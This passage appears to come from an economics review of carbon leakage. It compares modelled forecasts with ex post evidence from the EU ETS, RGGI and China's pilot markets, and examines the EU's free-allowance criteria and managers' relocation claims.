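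This design has no unregulated group for comparison and relies on changes in the carbon price, so the demand terms are essential. In a recession, Europeans buy less cement, both domestic and imported, and factories need fewer allowances, so imports and the carbon price fall together. A researcher who left out demand could mistake this correlation for leakage.

Boutabba and Lardic (2017) studied the same two industries, cement and steel, with a method that allows the effect of the carbon price to change over time. They found that the price did have an effect, and that its size varied from one period to another. The result for these industries therefore depends partly on the statistical method.

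Wang and Kuusi (2024) disagree most clearly with the earlier findings. In *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, they conclude that "some carbon leakage has in fact occurred" because of the ETS. Their working-paper version, *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (Kuusi and Wang, 2022), describes the method in detail. They used a gravity model with data on 60 countries and 14 manufacturing industries from 2000 to 2018, a much longer period than Naegele and Zaklan's data covered.

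In the main analysis, each trade flow scores 1 if only the importer's industry is in the ETS, −1 if only the exporter's is, and 0 if both or neither are. A higher score was associated with 5% more imports by value, 4% more CO2 per dollar of imports, and about 12% more total carbon in imports.

These figures combine changes in exports with changes in imports. A trade flow from Germany to Brazil scores −1, so the combined estimate rises if German exports become cleaner, just as it does if German imports become dirtier. When Kuusi and Wang separated the two directions, they found that the carbon intensity of exports from ETS countries had fallen by 6%, while that of their imports had risen by only about 1%. Most of the 4% therefore reflects cleaner European factories, which was the purpose of the policy.

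Some evidence of leakage remains after this separation. The carbon content of imports into ETS countries rose by about 9%, and the value of those countries' exports fell by about 8%. If foreign producers took over the lost sales, some emissions moved with them. The 9% rise is hard to reconcile with the other import results, though, because neither the value of imports nor their carbon intensity rose by much.

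Kuusi and Wang also say that leakage grew stronger in the later phases of the ETS, but their estimates for carbon content don't show this. The effect was about 13% in the second phase, but slightly negative and not statistically significant in the third, from 2013 to 2020.

Schroeder and Stracca's *Carbon leakage and international cooperation* cites a 2023 study by Böning and co-authors that also found leakage from the EU ETS. A fair summary is that most trade studies of the ETS found no leakage, a minority found some, and none found the very high rates that some models of cement and steel had predicted.

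### Electricity in the United States

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) caps emissions from power plants in several north-eastern US states. Power lines connect those states to neighbours outside the scheme, so a utility can respond to the carbon price by importing electricity instead of generating it more cleanly. According to Chen and colleagues, utilities in the RGGI states did import more electricity, mainly from nearby gas plants.

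A modern gas plant emits less than half as much CO2 per unit of electricity as a coal plant. If a coal plant inside the scheme generates less electricity and its emissions fall by 100 tonnes, gas plants outside might emit 40 tonnes to replace that electricity. The leakage rate would be 40%, but total emissions would still fall by 60 tonnes. Most of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed also found that coal power expanded slightly outside RGGI, which offsets more of the emissions cut than generating the same electricity from gas would.

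Both the carbon price and falling gas prices contributed to the switch to gas. In one of the reviewed studies, Zhou and Huang attributed a 2.98% rise in the share of gas to RGGI and a 5.17% rise to lower gas prices.

Chen and colleagues observe that electricity is the only area where forecasts and measurements clearly agree in direction. Electricity is also unusually easy to replace, so RGGI is fairly weak evidence about steel or chemicals.

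### Investment abroad

Several researchers have tested whether the EU ETS led companies to invest more outside Europe. The best-known studies cover Italy and Germany.

Borghesi and co-authors (2020) found that the ETS slightly increased the number of new foreign subsidiaries set up by Italian manufacturers. It had a larger effect on production in foreign subsidiaries, especially in industries that trade a lot. This suggests that companies mostly expanded plants they already had abroad, so a study that counts only new subsidiaries would miss much of the change.

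Koch and Basse Mama followed German multinationals from 1999 to 2013. Across all firms, the effect of the ETS on foreign investment was very small and not statistically significant. A small group of firms did invest more abroad, but these had relatively little fixed capital, which makes them easier to move. Kuusi and Wang point out that these firms were neither emission-intensive nor in the energy-intensive sectors that the ETS targets.

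In the German data, the heavy industries that warned most strongly about relocation were not the ones that moved. When a maker of light components opens a subsidiary in Asia because of European carbon costs, that counts as investment leakage, but very little CO2 moves with it.

Some evidence, however, points to polluting industries rather than light industry. Chen and colleagues describe work by D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, who found that investment leakage from the EU ETS was small overall but more pronounced in pollution-intensive industries. Another study in the review found that companies making cross-border mergers and acquisitions tended to avoid regions with emissions trading, particularly in carbon-intensive sectors.

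### China's pilot markets

Before launching its national carbon market, China ran pilot markets in several cities and provinces. Chen and colleagues found more consistent evidence of leakage in these pilots than in Europe, within three or four years of the pilots' start. They found this even though allowances cost about $5 a tonne on average, a price that would be expected to cause little leakage.

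Some of the leakage took place inside corporate groups. Two studies found that regulated firms had shifted emissions to sister companies that China's pilot carbon markets did not cover. Other studies found that regulated firms set up more subsidiaries in parts of China without a pilot, and in other countries.

Regional coverage probably explains part of this. A company that wants to escape a carbon price in one Chinese city can expand in another province, where it faces the same national laws and can often keep its suppliers and customers. A German company that leaves the EU gives up much more. Chen and colleagues suggest that leakage may be worse under regional systems in general, and the RGGI results fit that pattern. They also cite an argument that less energy-efficient countries respond more strongly to a carbon price.

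By contrast, leakage was negative in two regional systems in Japan, in Tokyo and the neighbouring prefecture of Saitama. Companies covered by these schemes cut emissions at their unregulated facilities as well as their regulated ones, because a company that has learned how to save energy in one building can do the same in another.

China's Belt and Road Initiative may also explain part of the Chinese investment results. The government was using it to promote overseas investment in the same years, which lowered the cost and risk of investing in the participating countries. One of the studies found that regulated firms invested even more in countries outside the initiative, so it can't account for all of the effect. Still, it is hard to say how much of this investment the carbon price caused.

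### The pooled results

Chen and colleagues combined the estimates of each kind in a meta-analysis. They first dropped 15 ex post studies because of a medium or high risk of bias, for example from a poorly chosen comparison group. The remaining studies measured such different things that they pooled them in four separate groups.

| What the studies measured | Data in the pool | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
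|---|---|---|---|
| International trade | 13 estimates from 3 studies | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity from outside the regulated area | 60 estimates from 4 studies | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions moved within firms | 4 studies | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment | 25 estimates from 4 studies | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

Only the investment effect is statistically significant. The electricity figure combines two very different results. For coal plants outside the regulated area, the average effect is 0.05, which is small but just about significant (0.00 to 0.09). For other plants, mostly gas, it is 0.39, with a very wide interval (−0.05 to 0.83).

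None of these numbers is a leakage rate. The trade figure of 0.03 means that emissions trading was associated with about 3% more trade of the kind that would suggest leakage, not that 3% of the emissions cut leaked. Likewise, the investment figure of 1.07 does not mean that leakage was 107%. The studies behind it measured the number or value of investments, not their emissions, and a new subsidiary might be a cement works or a sales office.

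The figures in the table can't be ranked against each other because none of the researchers converted the investment into tonnes of CO2. Chen and colleagues conclude that investment leakage is more pronounced than leakage through trade, and the statistical evidence for it is stronger. But the investment could easily cause fewer emissions than an increase in trade that is too small to detect.

To turn a trade effect into a leakage rate, a researcher needs to know how much carbon was emitted to make the imports and how much the policy cut emissions at home. Suppose a carbon price cuts a region's industrial emissions from 100 tonnes to 90, and making its imports of similar goods emitted 50 tonnes before the policy. If the emissions from making those imports grow by 3%, or 1.5 tonnes, the leakage rate is 1.5 divided by 10, or 15%. The ends of the confidence interval, −3% and 9%, would correspond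 to leakage rates of −15% and 45%.

These quantities are invented, though a 10% domestic cut is roughly what researchers have found for firms in the EU ETS. The example shows that a "statistically insignificant" effect on trade can be compatible with no leakage, with the 14% average that Branger and Quirion found in models, and with much higher leakage. Such a null result is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it provides little evidence about the moderate ones.

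### Studies that calculate a leakage rate

Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, tried to solve this problem by estimating changes in trade and domestic emissions together. They used differences in energy prices because carbon prices had been too low and too uniform for their effects to be measured well. Taxes and levies explain much of the difference in energy prices between countries, and a fuel tax affects a factory in much the same way as a carbon price. Their data cover 38 countries and 21 sectors from 2005 to 2015.

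They first estimated how carbon flows respond when energy prices rise by 1%. The carbon embodied in a country's exports falls by about 0.32%, and its domestic emissions fall by about 0.52%. The carbon in its imports barely changes (it rises by 0.016%, which is not statistically significant). They then calculated each country's leakage rate:

leakage rate = (fall in exported carbon + rise in imported carbon) / fall in domestic emissions

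In the sectors studied, the United States emitted about 2,767 million tonnes. Its exports embodied 259 million tonnes and its imports 999 million. If its energy prices rise by 10%, exported carbon falls by 8.3 million tonnes, imported carbon rises by 1.6 million and domestic emissions fall by 145 million. The leakage rate is therefore (8.3 + 1.6)/145, or about 7%.

The average leakage rate across the 38 countries is 25%. The rate is about 15% for the 14 longest-standing EU members and the UK, treated as one bloc. Small open economies have the highest rates (38% for Austria and 44% for Luxembourg) because they trade so much relative to what they emit. The 25% average gives Luxembourg the same weight as China, so the 15% figure is the better guide to a policy that covers most of Europe.

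In these results, nearly all the leakage comes through lost exports. Misch and Wingender suggest that this may be why earlier researchers, some of whom looked mainly at imports, found so little leakage. Customers at home may keep buying domestic goods while customers in other countries switch.

However, Misch and Wingender inferred the increase in foreign emissions rather than observing it. They assumed that a country's carbon price doesn't change the amount of carbon that foreigners consume, so every tonne of carbon lost from US exports is counted as a tonne emitted abroad. If some foreign customers bought less steel or switched to a cleaner supplier, the true rate would be lower. The method also leaves out the energy channel, which would raise the rate. Misch and Wingender acknowledge that their estimates could be too high or too low.

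Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of actual carbon prices in *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing*. They used satellite data to track emissions from individual cement and steel plants in 140 countries. On average, a price increase of $1 a tonne led plants to cut emissions by 1.3%. They then used a gravity model to estimate how differences in carbon prices affected trade, and estimated that leakage through trade offset about 13% of the domestic cut. In the underlying paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, they describe the 13% figure as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

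The 13% is far below the 70% or more that some models forecast for cement and steel, but carbon prices were also low, and many of the plants received free allowances or other government support.

The most recent estimate comes from Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*. They used data from 2000 to 2020 to calculate leakage rates for 14 manufacturing sectors in each of 49 countries. The median rate was about 3%, but the mean was 14%. The mean can be this far above the median when most rates are low and a few are very high. For example, five sectors with rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 60% would have a median of 3% and a mean of 14%.

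The high rates were mostly in small open economies and in emission-intensive sectors such as basic metals. This pattern is more useful than any single average to a government deciding which industries to protect, because it suggests that most sectors need little protection from leakage and a few may need a lot.

| Study | Coverage | Period | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misch and Wingender | 21 sectors in 38 countries, using energy prices | 2005–2015 | 25% on average, 15% for 14 EU countries and the UK |
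| Teusch and colleagues | Cement and steel plants in 140 countries, using carbon prices | 2015–2022 | 13% |
| Hemmerlé and colleagues | 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries, using the stringency of climate policy | 2000–2020 | 3% median, 14% mean |

The studies disagree about how the leakage happens. Teusch and colleagues found that countries with higher carbon prices imported more but did not turn to dirtier suppliers. Hemmerlé and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the cement and steel study, found that carbon taxes and emissions trading raised both the volume and the carbon intensity of imports. Subsidies and other support for clean technology tended to lower the carbon intensity of imports.

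An older and more disputed estimate is much higher. Aichele and Felbermayr compared countries with emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol to countries without them. They found that the targets led committed countries to import about 8% more embodied carbon from the others, and calculated a leakage rate of around 40%. Critics point out that the treaty applied to whole countries rather than particular sectors, which makes its effect hard to separate from other changes in those countries at the time. For example, China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, just as many of the committed countries were ratifying the treaty, and its exports to rich countries grew very quickly afterwards.

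### The years of high prices

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a time when carbon was cheap. An EU allowance cost about €3 at its low point in 2013 and around €80 in January 2022. Naegele and Zaklan's data end in 2011, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' in 2014, and Kuusi and Wang's in 2018. Chen and colleagues searched the literature in May 2024 and found that most studies of trade covered only the first three phases of the EU ETS, which ran until 2020.

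Teusch and colleagues come closest, with carbon prices up to December 2021 and emissions up to 2022. But most of the plants in their data paid no carbon price, and the average across all plants was only $10.90 a tonne at the end of 2021. They suggest that price differences between countries may not yet have been large enough to shift much trade.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues accompanied their data with a theoretical model of a multinational company, in which leakage does not rise steadily with the carbon price. The low-price results therefore can't safely be extended in a straight line to higher prices. At very low prices, developing cleaner technology isn't worth the cost, so the company shifts a little production abroad. At somewhat higher prices, it invests in cleaner technology and uses it in all its plants, which can reduce emissions abroad. At still higher prices, so little production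 remains in Europe that the investment no longer pays, and leakage becomes positive again. The model does not give the prices at which these changes would happen, and the EU data from before 2021 are not enough to determine them.

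## Why the forecasts and the findings differ

Forecasters and the economists who later studied the data disagree less than a reader would think from their headline figures. Forecasts of leakage through trade in goods are close to most of the rates economists have since calculated. The wide gaps are in cement and steel, where modellers assumed a much stricter policy than the one Europe adopted. Studies of actual carbon markets leave out leakage through fuel markets, so forecasts of it can't be compared with their findings.

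### Comparing like with like

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues put an upper limit of 14% on leakage inside multinationals. That is about half the 27% average of the forecasts that Chen and colleagues collected, and a fifth of the 70% that Ponssard and Walker forecast for cement. But it is compatible with nearly all of the 3–15% range that Grubb and colleagues report for trade-related leakage in models.

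The limit covers only leakage inside companies, so even the 27% average could be consistent with it. Total leakage could be 27% with none of it inside multinationals.

The 27% average also mixes different kinds of forecasts. Of the modelling studies Chen and colleagues reviewed, 37% cover only the energy sector, where electricity imports make leakage easy, and 42% cover all sectors. They screened the ex post studies for bias but not the forecasts, because there is no standard tool for appraising models, so the average may include some weak models. They call the average illustrative and warn against applying it to other trading systems.

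It makes more sense to compare each kind of forecast with the nearest measurement:

| Kind of leakage | Forecast | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade in goods | 3–15% (Grubb and colleagues) | 15% for 14 EU countries and the UK (Misch and Wingender); 3% median and 14% mean (Hemmerlé and colleagues) |
| Cement and steel | From about 20% to 75%, depending on the model | 13% (Teusch and colleagues) |
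| Electricity across US state borders | 45% for California | More imports, but no pooled leakage rate |
| World fuel markets | Usually more than the competitiveness channel (Böhringer and Rosendahl) | None |

The first row shows almost no gap, while the second shows a large one.

### A milder policy than the models assumed

Ponssard and Walker assumed that cement makers would buy every allowance at auction, at up to €50 a tonne. In practice, European heavy industry received most of its allowances free, and the price fell as low as €3.

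Suppose a steelmaker emits 2 tonnes of CO2 for each tonne of steel. If it buys all its allowances at €50 each, its costs rise by €100 per tonne of steel. If it receives 90% of them free and buys the rest at €5 each, its costs rise by €1 per tonne. A forecast of leakage in the first case can be right even if no leakage occurs in the second.

Prices were low partly because governments issued too many allowances. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues describe the trial phase's caps as too generous. Companies also could not save their allowances for the next phase. Joltreau and Sommerfeld's review of the EU ETS, cited by Chen and colleagues, lists over-allocation among the reasons researchers have found so little leakage.

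However, the leakage rate can be the same at a low carbon price as at a high one. If a price of €50 cuts domestic emissions by 10 tonnes and raises emissions abroad by 2 tonnes, a price of €5 might cut domestic emissions by 1 tonne and raise emissions abroad by 0.2. Leakage is 20% in both cases, but the smaller increase is much harder to find in the data. Low prices are therefore a better explanation for why researchers could have missed leakage than for why the rate would be low.

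Free allowances can lower the leakage rate itself, because in the EU they work partly as a subsidy for producing at home. In the forecasts that Chen and colleagues analysed, subsidies tied to output lowered leakage by about 6.5 percentage points, though this effect is not statistically significant and only 11% of the estimates included such a subsidy. A reduction of that size would bring a 27% forecast down to about 20%. The effect could be larger in an industry with more leakage to prevent, but on this evidence free allowances explain only part of the gap between a 70% forecast and no detectable leakage.

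### Passing on the cost

A modeller who assumes stronger competition than firms actually face will underestimate how much of the carbon cost those firms can pass on to customers, and will therefore forecast too much leakage.

The evidence for this explanation is strongest for electricity. Grubb and colleagues report that generators in liberalised markets pass on the full carbon cost, while those in tightly regulated markets such as South Korea pass on almost none. But most electricity markets face little foreign competition, so generators can raise prices without much risk. For industrial goods, pass-through depends on trade barriers, the number of rivals a firm has and spare capacity worldwide.

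Joltreau and Sommerfeld also list pass-through as an explanation. Chen and colleagues add that a few producers with substantial mark-ups dominate some regulated industries, including cement and chemicals. These producers have room to absorb a carbon cost. But concentration does not guarantee low leakage, since Ritz also assumes a market of a few large firms in the 75% forecast for steel.

Pass-through and free allocation are partly rival explanations. A firm with free allowances may still raise its prices as if it had paid for them, since it could have sold them instead (which can produce windfall profits). Its customers then face the full carbon price and could switch to imports. If they stay, something other than free allowances is keeping production at home. But if the firm holds its prices down to protect its output and the free allowances tied to it, its customers never face the carbon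 price, and its sales don't show whether they would have left. With reliable pass-through figures for each product, researchers could judge much better how much free allocation mattered.

### Immobile plants and trade frictions

Caron (2022), in *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage*, argues that trade frictions are generally strong compared with the differences in energy prices that climate policy creates. Trade frictions are things that make buying across a border more expensive or difficult, such as freight, tariffs or the work of approving a new supplier.

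Suppose imported steel costs a German carmaker €40 a tonne more than domestic steel, after freight and tariffs. The carmaker won't switch if carbon costs add €20 to the price of a tonne of domestic steel, but imports become cheaper if they add €60. If many buyers are in this position, the leakage rate really is lower at low carbon prices, and it could rise quickly once carbon prices are high enough to make imports cheaper.

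Studies of energy prices are consistent with strong frictions. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, these studies tend to find that a 1% rise in energy prices increases net imports by 0.1% to 0.8%, with significant effects only in energy-intensive industries.

Frictions can explain why forecast and measured leakage are both usually modest, but they do not explain much of the difference between them. Chen and colleagues report Caron's observation that historical estimates of trade elasticities heavily constrain the leakage rates in general equilibrium models. If buyers were slow to switch suppliers in the past, the simulated buyers are slow to switch too. Frictions better explain why the highest forecasts, which mostly treat foreign and domestic goods as nearly identical, did not come true.

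Caron concludes that there is "some, but not too much" leakage, with economy-wide rates of 10–30% on average and severe effects in some sectors. Caron does not think this justifies using leakage as an argument against climate policy. Caron also notes that ex post studies cannot estimate economy-wide leakage, so the 10–30% range presumably comes mostly from simulations and should not count as independent confirmation of the forecasts.

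Heavy industry's immobile plants also slow leakage, so a forecaster who expects production to move quickly will overestimate it in the early years. But most modellers make the opposite simplification. Chen and colleagues note that modelling studies often ignore investment leakage because they assume that capital cannot move between countries. Forecasts from these studies may therefore underestimate leakage through investment.

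### Cleaner production

Companies can also cut emissions without producing less, which leaves no lost output for foreign rivals to replace. Leakage therefore depends on how much of the domestic cut comes from lower output. By Ritz's formula, if foreign mills emit 1.2 times as much per tonne as domestic mills and replace three quarters of the lost output, leakage is 45% when half of the cut comes from lower output and 9% when a tenth does.

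Some evidence suggests that only a small share of the emissions cuts in the EU ETS came from lower output. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a study by Colmer and co-authors that used administrative data on French manufacturers. It found that regulated firms cut their emissions by 8–12% compared with unregulated firms, with no reduction in employment or value added. If they did so mainly through cleaner production, a forecaster who expected them to produce less would have overestimated leakage. Free allowances could still have been one reason these firms did not shrink.

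Misch and Wingender at first found something similar with energy prices. When energy prices rise by 10%, industries use about 3.5% less energy and their value added falls by about 2.2%. The fall in value added is not statistically significant in their data for 2005 to 2015, but it became significant when they extended the data back to 1995. An economist with only the shorter series could have concluded that higher energy costs do not reduce output.

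The spread of clean technology to other countries would lower leakage further, but there is little evidence of it. None of the ex post studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed tests this effect directly, though companies in Tokyo and Saitama cut emissions at their unregulated sites. In all four samples that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues analyzed, regulated companies' emissions outside Europe rose slightly relative to other companies', though none of the differences was statistically significant. These estimates do not support the statement in their introduction that regulated multinationals reduced emissions outside Europe as well as inside it.

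### What the measurements could have missed

Some of the gap probably comes from leakage that researchers could not detect. Studies of the firms that matter most are particularly prone to low statistical power, meaning they have a small chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues tested whether the ETS had a different effect on multinationals that also operated in places with lax climate policy. Among manufacturers in sectors on the carbon leakage list, the estimated effect on Europe's share of emissions was 2.3 percentage points a year worse for companies with operations in lax places than for the rest. Leakage would produce a difference in this direction, but the same estimates also imply that regulated companies with operations in lax places kept their European share about as well as unregulated ones did. The sample contained only 210 companies and the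 margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the result is hardly evidence for or against leakage.

Most ex post studies also cannot detect leakage through the energy channel. They compare regulated firms or countries with unregulated ones, but both groups buy fuel at world prices. If European climate policy makes coal cheaper, it does so for both groups, so the comparison doesn't show the effect. Suppose a general equilibrium model forecasts leakage of 14%, with 8 points from fuel markets and 6 from trade. If a study using trade data later finds leakage of 6%, it confirms the trade part of the forecast, even though its estimate is less than half the forecast total.

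The omission could be important for electricity. Chen and colleagues cite a forecast by Daubanes and co-authors of 42% leakage. Daubanes and co-authors add that American coal exports and extra gas production around the world may push total leakage above 100%. A study of power plants in neighbouring states would miss coal burned in Asia.

Teusch and colleagues point out another gap, which they call downstream leakage. If a carbon price makes European steel more expensive, a manufacturer that uses steel may move its factory abroad. Their 13% estimate covers trade in cement and steel but not in products made from them.

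Short study periods matter mainly for investment leakage, which is usually slow, although it appeared within a few years in China's pilot markets.

All of these problems except low power make measured leakage lower than total leakage. Low power can hide a negative effect as easily as a positive one.

### Would leakage have stayed low without free allowances?

Grubb and colleagues find the lack of strong evidence for leakage "hardly surprising" because governments gave out generous free allowances to prevent it. They think the findings do not rule out higher leakage at higher carbon prices without free allowances. Sato and Burke, two climate policy researchers, make the same argument and add that carbon prices were low in most regions until recently. Sato also worked on the review by Grubb and colleagues, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

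The question matters more as climate targets tighten. Industrial production accounts for about 40% of global emissions from fossil fuels and industry, according to Grubb and colleagues, and cutting emissions in some key sectors could cost more than €100 a tonne. They argue that governments cannot reach net zero while exempting these industries. Policymakers therefore most need to know what happens without protection, but the European data contain very little evidence about it.

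In the EU, a steelmaker that moves production abroad loses free allowances, so free allocation gives it a reason to stay. This weakens the argument that the missing leakage is good evidence that moving was unprofitable. That argument assumes a steelmaker could keep its European allowances after moving and sell them, so free allocation would not stop it from leaving if it could earn more that way.

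Another reply is that leakage stayed small even where protection was weaker. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no leakage in their full sample, which includes companies outside the sectors on the EU's carbon leakage list. This test is imperfect because the EU left those sectors off the list when it judged them less at risk, and many of them still received some free allowances. Companies in the listed sectors showed no leakage either, but they had the most protection. The researchers also considered whether free allowances might have worked so well that they attracted emissions to Europe, but the effect they estimated was indistinguishable from zero.

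Energy prices offer a better test because manufacturers do not receive free allowances to make up for paying more for gas. Misch and Wingender still found leakage of only about 15% for the bloc of 14 EU countries and the UK. In industries that use a lot of energy and trade heavily, the carbon in imports and exports did not respond significantly more strongly to energy prices than in other industries. But these industries' domestic emissions fell by only about 3.6% for a 10% price rise, compared with 6.1% in other industries. The same change in traded carbon would therefore offset a larger share of their emissions cut, so their leakage rate would be higher.

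*Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU, a lesson learned*, by Böning, Di Nino and Folger, finds that some leakage occurred despite shielding. It also estimates that the ETS reduced EU emissions by 2–2.5 percentage points a year. A European Central Bank article that draws on the same analysis reports that multinationals which shifted purchases of high-emission inputs outside the EU expanded production more than those that did not, and that this difference grew rapidly as allowance prices rose. This correlation between sourcing and output does not give a leakage rate, but it is a reason not to assume that companies will respond to an €80 carbon price as they did to a €5 one.

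Free allocation probably explains part of why leakage in European heavy industry was lower than forecast. The energy-price results suggest that average leakage would be moderate without free allocation. They are weak evidence about a coastal cement plant that pays the full carbon price for every tonne it emits, and neither side has good data on that case.

### What is left for biased claims to explain

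Almost all of the gap between academic forecasts and later measurements can be explained without assuming that anyone exaggerated. For trade in goods, the forecasts and the calculated rates largely overlap. For cement and steel, auctioning, higher prices and nearly identical products explain much of the difference, and the remaining uncertainty runs in both directions.

Industry also did not write most of the academic models. Chen and colleagues searched only for articles in English-language journals, so the 27% average excludes reports that trade associations published themselves. Industry influence is still possible, since they did not examine the modellers' funding or ties to companies, and modellers may have relied on firms for some of their cost data. But the highest forecasts follow from openly stated assumptions, which any reader can change.

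Bias could more easily have affected which forecasts people quoted. Published leakage rates ran from −8% to 90%, so a cement company could cite a figure of 70% without falsifying anything, while leaving out the other forecasts and the assumption behind the 70% that the company would pay for all its allowances.

People also use "leakage" in two senses, which Sato and Burke say largely explains the conflicting statements made to a committee of British MPs for a hearing in November 2021. The chemical industry told the committee in writing that leakage was already happening in its sector, while a witness said there was no real evidence of it. Researchers who say there is no evidence mean leakage that climate policy causes. People who say it is already happening may mean the general movement of industry abroad, which also depends on wages, raw materials, taxes and exchange rates. Even in that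 broader sense, the trend had turned. Grubb and colleagues report that rich countries' net imports of embodied CO2 from the rest of the world peaked in 2006 and had fallen below their 2000 level by 2019, mainly because traded goods became less carbon-intensive to make.

An industry that blames climate policy for all of this movement overstates leakage, whether or not it means to. If firms' interests distorted the debate, what companies told governments should differ from what academic forecasters published at the time.

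## What firms gained by claiming they might relocate

Companies had a strong financial reason to tell governments that carbon costs might drive them abroad. The EU had planned to phase in auctioning of industry's allowances from 2013. Carbon-intensive industries opposed the plan. They convinced lawmakers that full auctioning would harm their competitiveness, according to *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk* (Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2013). In 2009 the EU decided to keep giving free allowances to sectors it judged at risk of leakage.

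The EU used sector statistics to decide which whole sectors to put on the carbon leakage list, so a company did not have to prove that it would leave, or even threaten to. Warnings about relocation therefore benefited firms collectively, by shaping the rules.

### What a place on the list was worth

For 2013 to 2020, the EU calculated most plants' free allowances with this formula:

free allowances = benchmark × past output × reduction factor × correction factor

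The benchmark was the average emissions per unit of product at the cleanest 10% of EU plants. Past output was usually the plant's median for 2005 to 2008. The correction factor scaled down everyone's allocation if the total was too large for the cap. The reduction factor stayed at 1 for sectors on the carbon leakage list, and for other sectors it fell in a straight line from 0.8 in 2013 to 0.3 in 2020.

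Before the correction factor, a plant whose benchmark multiplied by its past output came to 100,000 tonnes a year would have received 800,000 free allowances over the eight years if its sector was on the list, and 440,000 if it was not. The extra 360,000 allowances would have been worth €10.8 million at a carbon price of €30, or €1.8 million at €5.

### How a sector got on the list

The EU used two measures. The first was carbon cost, which adds what a sector would pay for its allowances to the rise in its electricity bill, and divides the total by the sector's gross value added (roughly, its sales minus what it buys from other firms). The other was trade intensity, meaning imports plus exports as a share of the EU market for the sector's products. A sector could qualify in any of three ways:

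| Route onto the list | Carbon cost | Trade intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Both measures | Above 5% | Above 10% |
| Carbon cost alone | Above 30% | Any |
| Trade alone | Any | Above 30% |

The resulting lists for 2013–2020 included over 150 sectors, which accounted for about 97% of industrial emissions. Martin and colleagues got about 85% when they applied the criteria to 4,254 manufacturing firms, and another estimate they cite implies 77%. By all three estimates, the exception covered most of the industry that auctioning was supposed to reach.

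Most listed sectors qualified through trade alone, and most of those had carbon costs below 5%. A sector with almost no emissions could be officially classed as at risk of carbon leakage because it exported a lot. Such a sector would have received few allowances, but Martin and colleagues found that the trade-only group also had more emissions than any other group on the list.

The criteria also relied on EU-wide averages. Sato, Neuhoff and colleagues (2014) applied the criteria to British and German data and found that a sector's exposure could differ between countries.

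### The €30 assumption

The Commission calculated carbon costs by assuming an allowance price of €30. It kept that assumption for the second list, which took effect in 2015, although the actual price had fallen as low as €3 in 2013.

Suppose a sector has a trade intensity of 20% and emits 2 kg of CO2 per euro of value added, including emissions from the electricity it uses. At €30 a tonne, its carbon cost is 6% of value added, which is above the 5% threshold, so it goes on the list. At €5 a tonne, the cost is 1%, and the sector stays off the list unless it emits at least 10 kg per euro.

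The €30 assumption was defensible at first. The EU decided on the first list in 2009 for use from 2013, so it had to assume a future price, and €30 was not far above the €24 that allowances cost in 2008. By 2014, when the EU adopted the second list, €30 was much harder to defend as a forecast. The assumption did not affect the sectors that qualified through trade alone, which would have been on the list even at a carbon price of zero.

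### What managers told researchers

When the EU adopted these criteria, nobody had shown that they were related to the risk of relocation. To find out whether they were, Martin and colleagues interviewed managers at 761 manufacturing firms by telephone between August and November 2009. The firms were in Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Poland and the UK, and 446 of them were in the ETS.

Interviewers asked each manager whether carbon pricing would force the firm to outsource part of the site's production or close the site, assuming the firm had to pay for all its allowances. They then scored the site's vulnerability from 1 to 5, where 1 meant no harm, 3 meant at least 10% of production or jobs would be lost, and 5 meant the plant would close.

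The average score was 1.87 for all firms and 2.14 for firms in the ETS. Glass, iron and steel, fuels and other mineral products were among the highest-scoring industries, but there was no industry where the average manager expected to close and relocate.

Managers had an obvious reason to exaggerate, so the researchers took several precautions. They did not tell managers that the answers would be scored. Interviewers asked open questions and knew nothing about the firm except its contact details. A colleague listened in on a random subset of interviews and scored the answers separately.

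The researchers then compared the scores with other evidence, which managers had less reason to distort. Firms with low scores tended to say they could pass on more of their costs and had fewer competitors outside the EU. In separate data with more than 460,000 yearly observations of firms, relatively expensive domestic energy had a less favourable effect on employment in high-scoring sectors than in others. The difference was small, and the estimated effect on jobs was slightly positive even in those sectors.

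Managers who expected free allowances might also have understated their vulnerability, which would have biased the scores in the other direction. If they had, scores should have jumped at the thresholds for getting onto the list, but the researchers found no significant jump.

These checks are stronger evidence that the scores rank firms correctly than that their overall level is right. If every manager had exaggerated by the same amount, the correlations would be the same. In an earlier version of the paper, Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2012) wrote that the data did not support the worry that managers overstated the risk, since the average firm expected to cut production or jobs by well under 10%. That rules out extreme exaggeration by most managers, but the true risk could still have been lower than they said, in which case the free allowances were even more generous than the study suggests.

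### Trade exposure was a poor guide

In *On the empirical content of carbon leakage criteria* (2014), the same team tested the EU's criteria against interviews with almost 400 managers at regulated firms. Carbon intensity, their name for the carbon cost measure, was strongly correlated with relocation risk. Overall trade exposure was not, although most of the exemptions were based on it.

This is partly because trade intensity counts exports as well as imports. High imports suggest that customers can easily buy from abroad, but high exports may mean that a sector has skills or suppliers at home that it could not easily replace elsewhere. Martin and colleagues give the example of Swiss watches, which have high trade intensity because foreigners want them.

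The team proposed two ways to tighten the list without increasing relocation risk among the sectors that would lose their exemption. The EU could list trade-exposed sectors only if they were also carbon-intensive, or count only trade with less developed countries. The team estimated that such changes would raise up to €3 billion a year in extra auction revenue.

That estimate also assumes a carbon price of €30, so it amounts to about 100 million allowances a year, which would have been worth €500 million at €5 each. The 2012 version of the other paper put the gain from the first change at €6.7 billion, so the figure also depends on the data and methods.

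### Paying where it changes the decision

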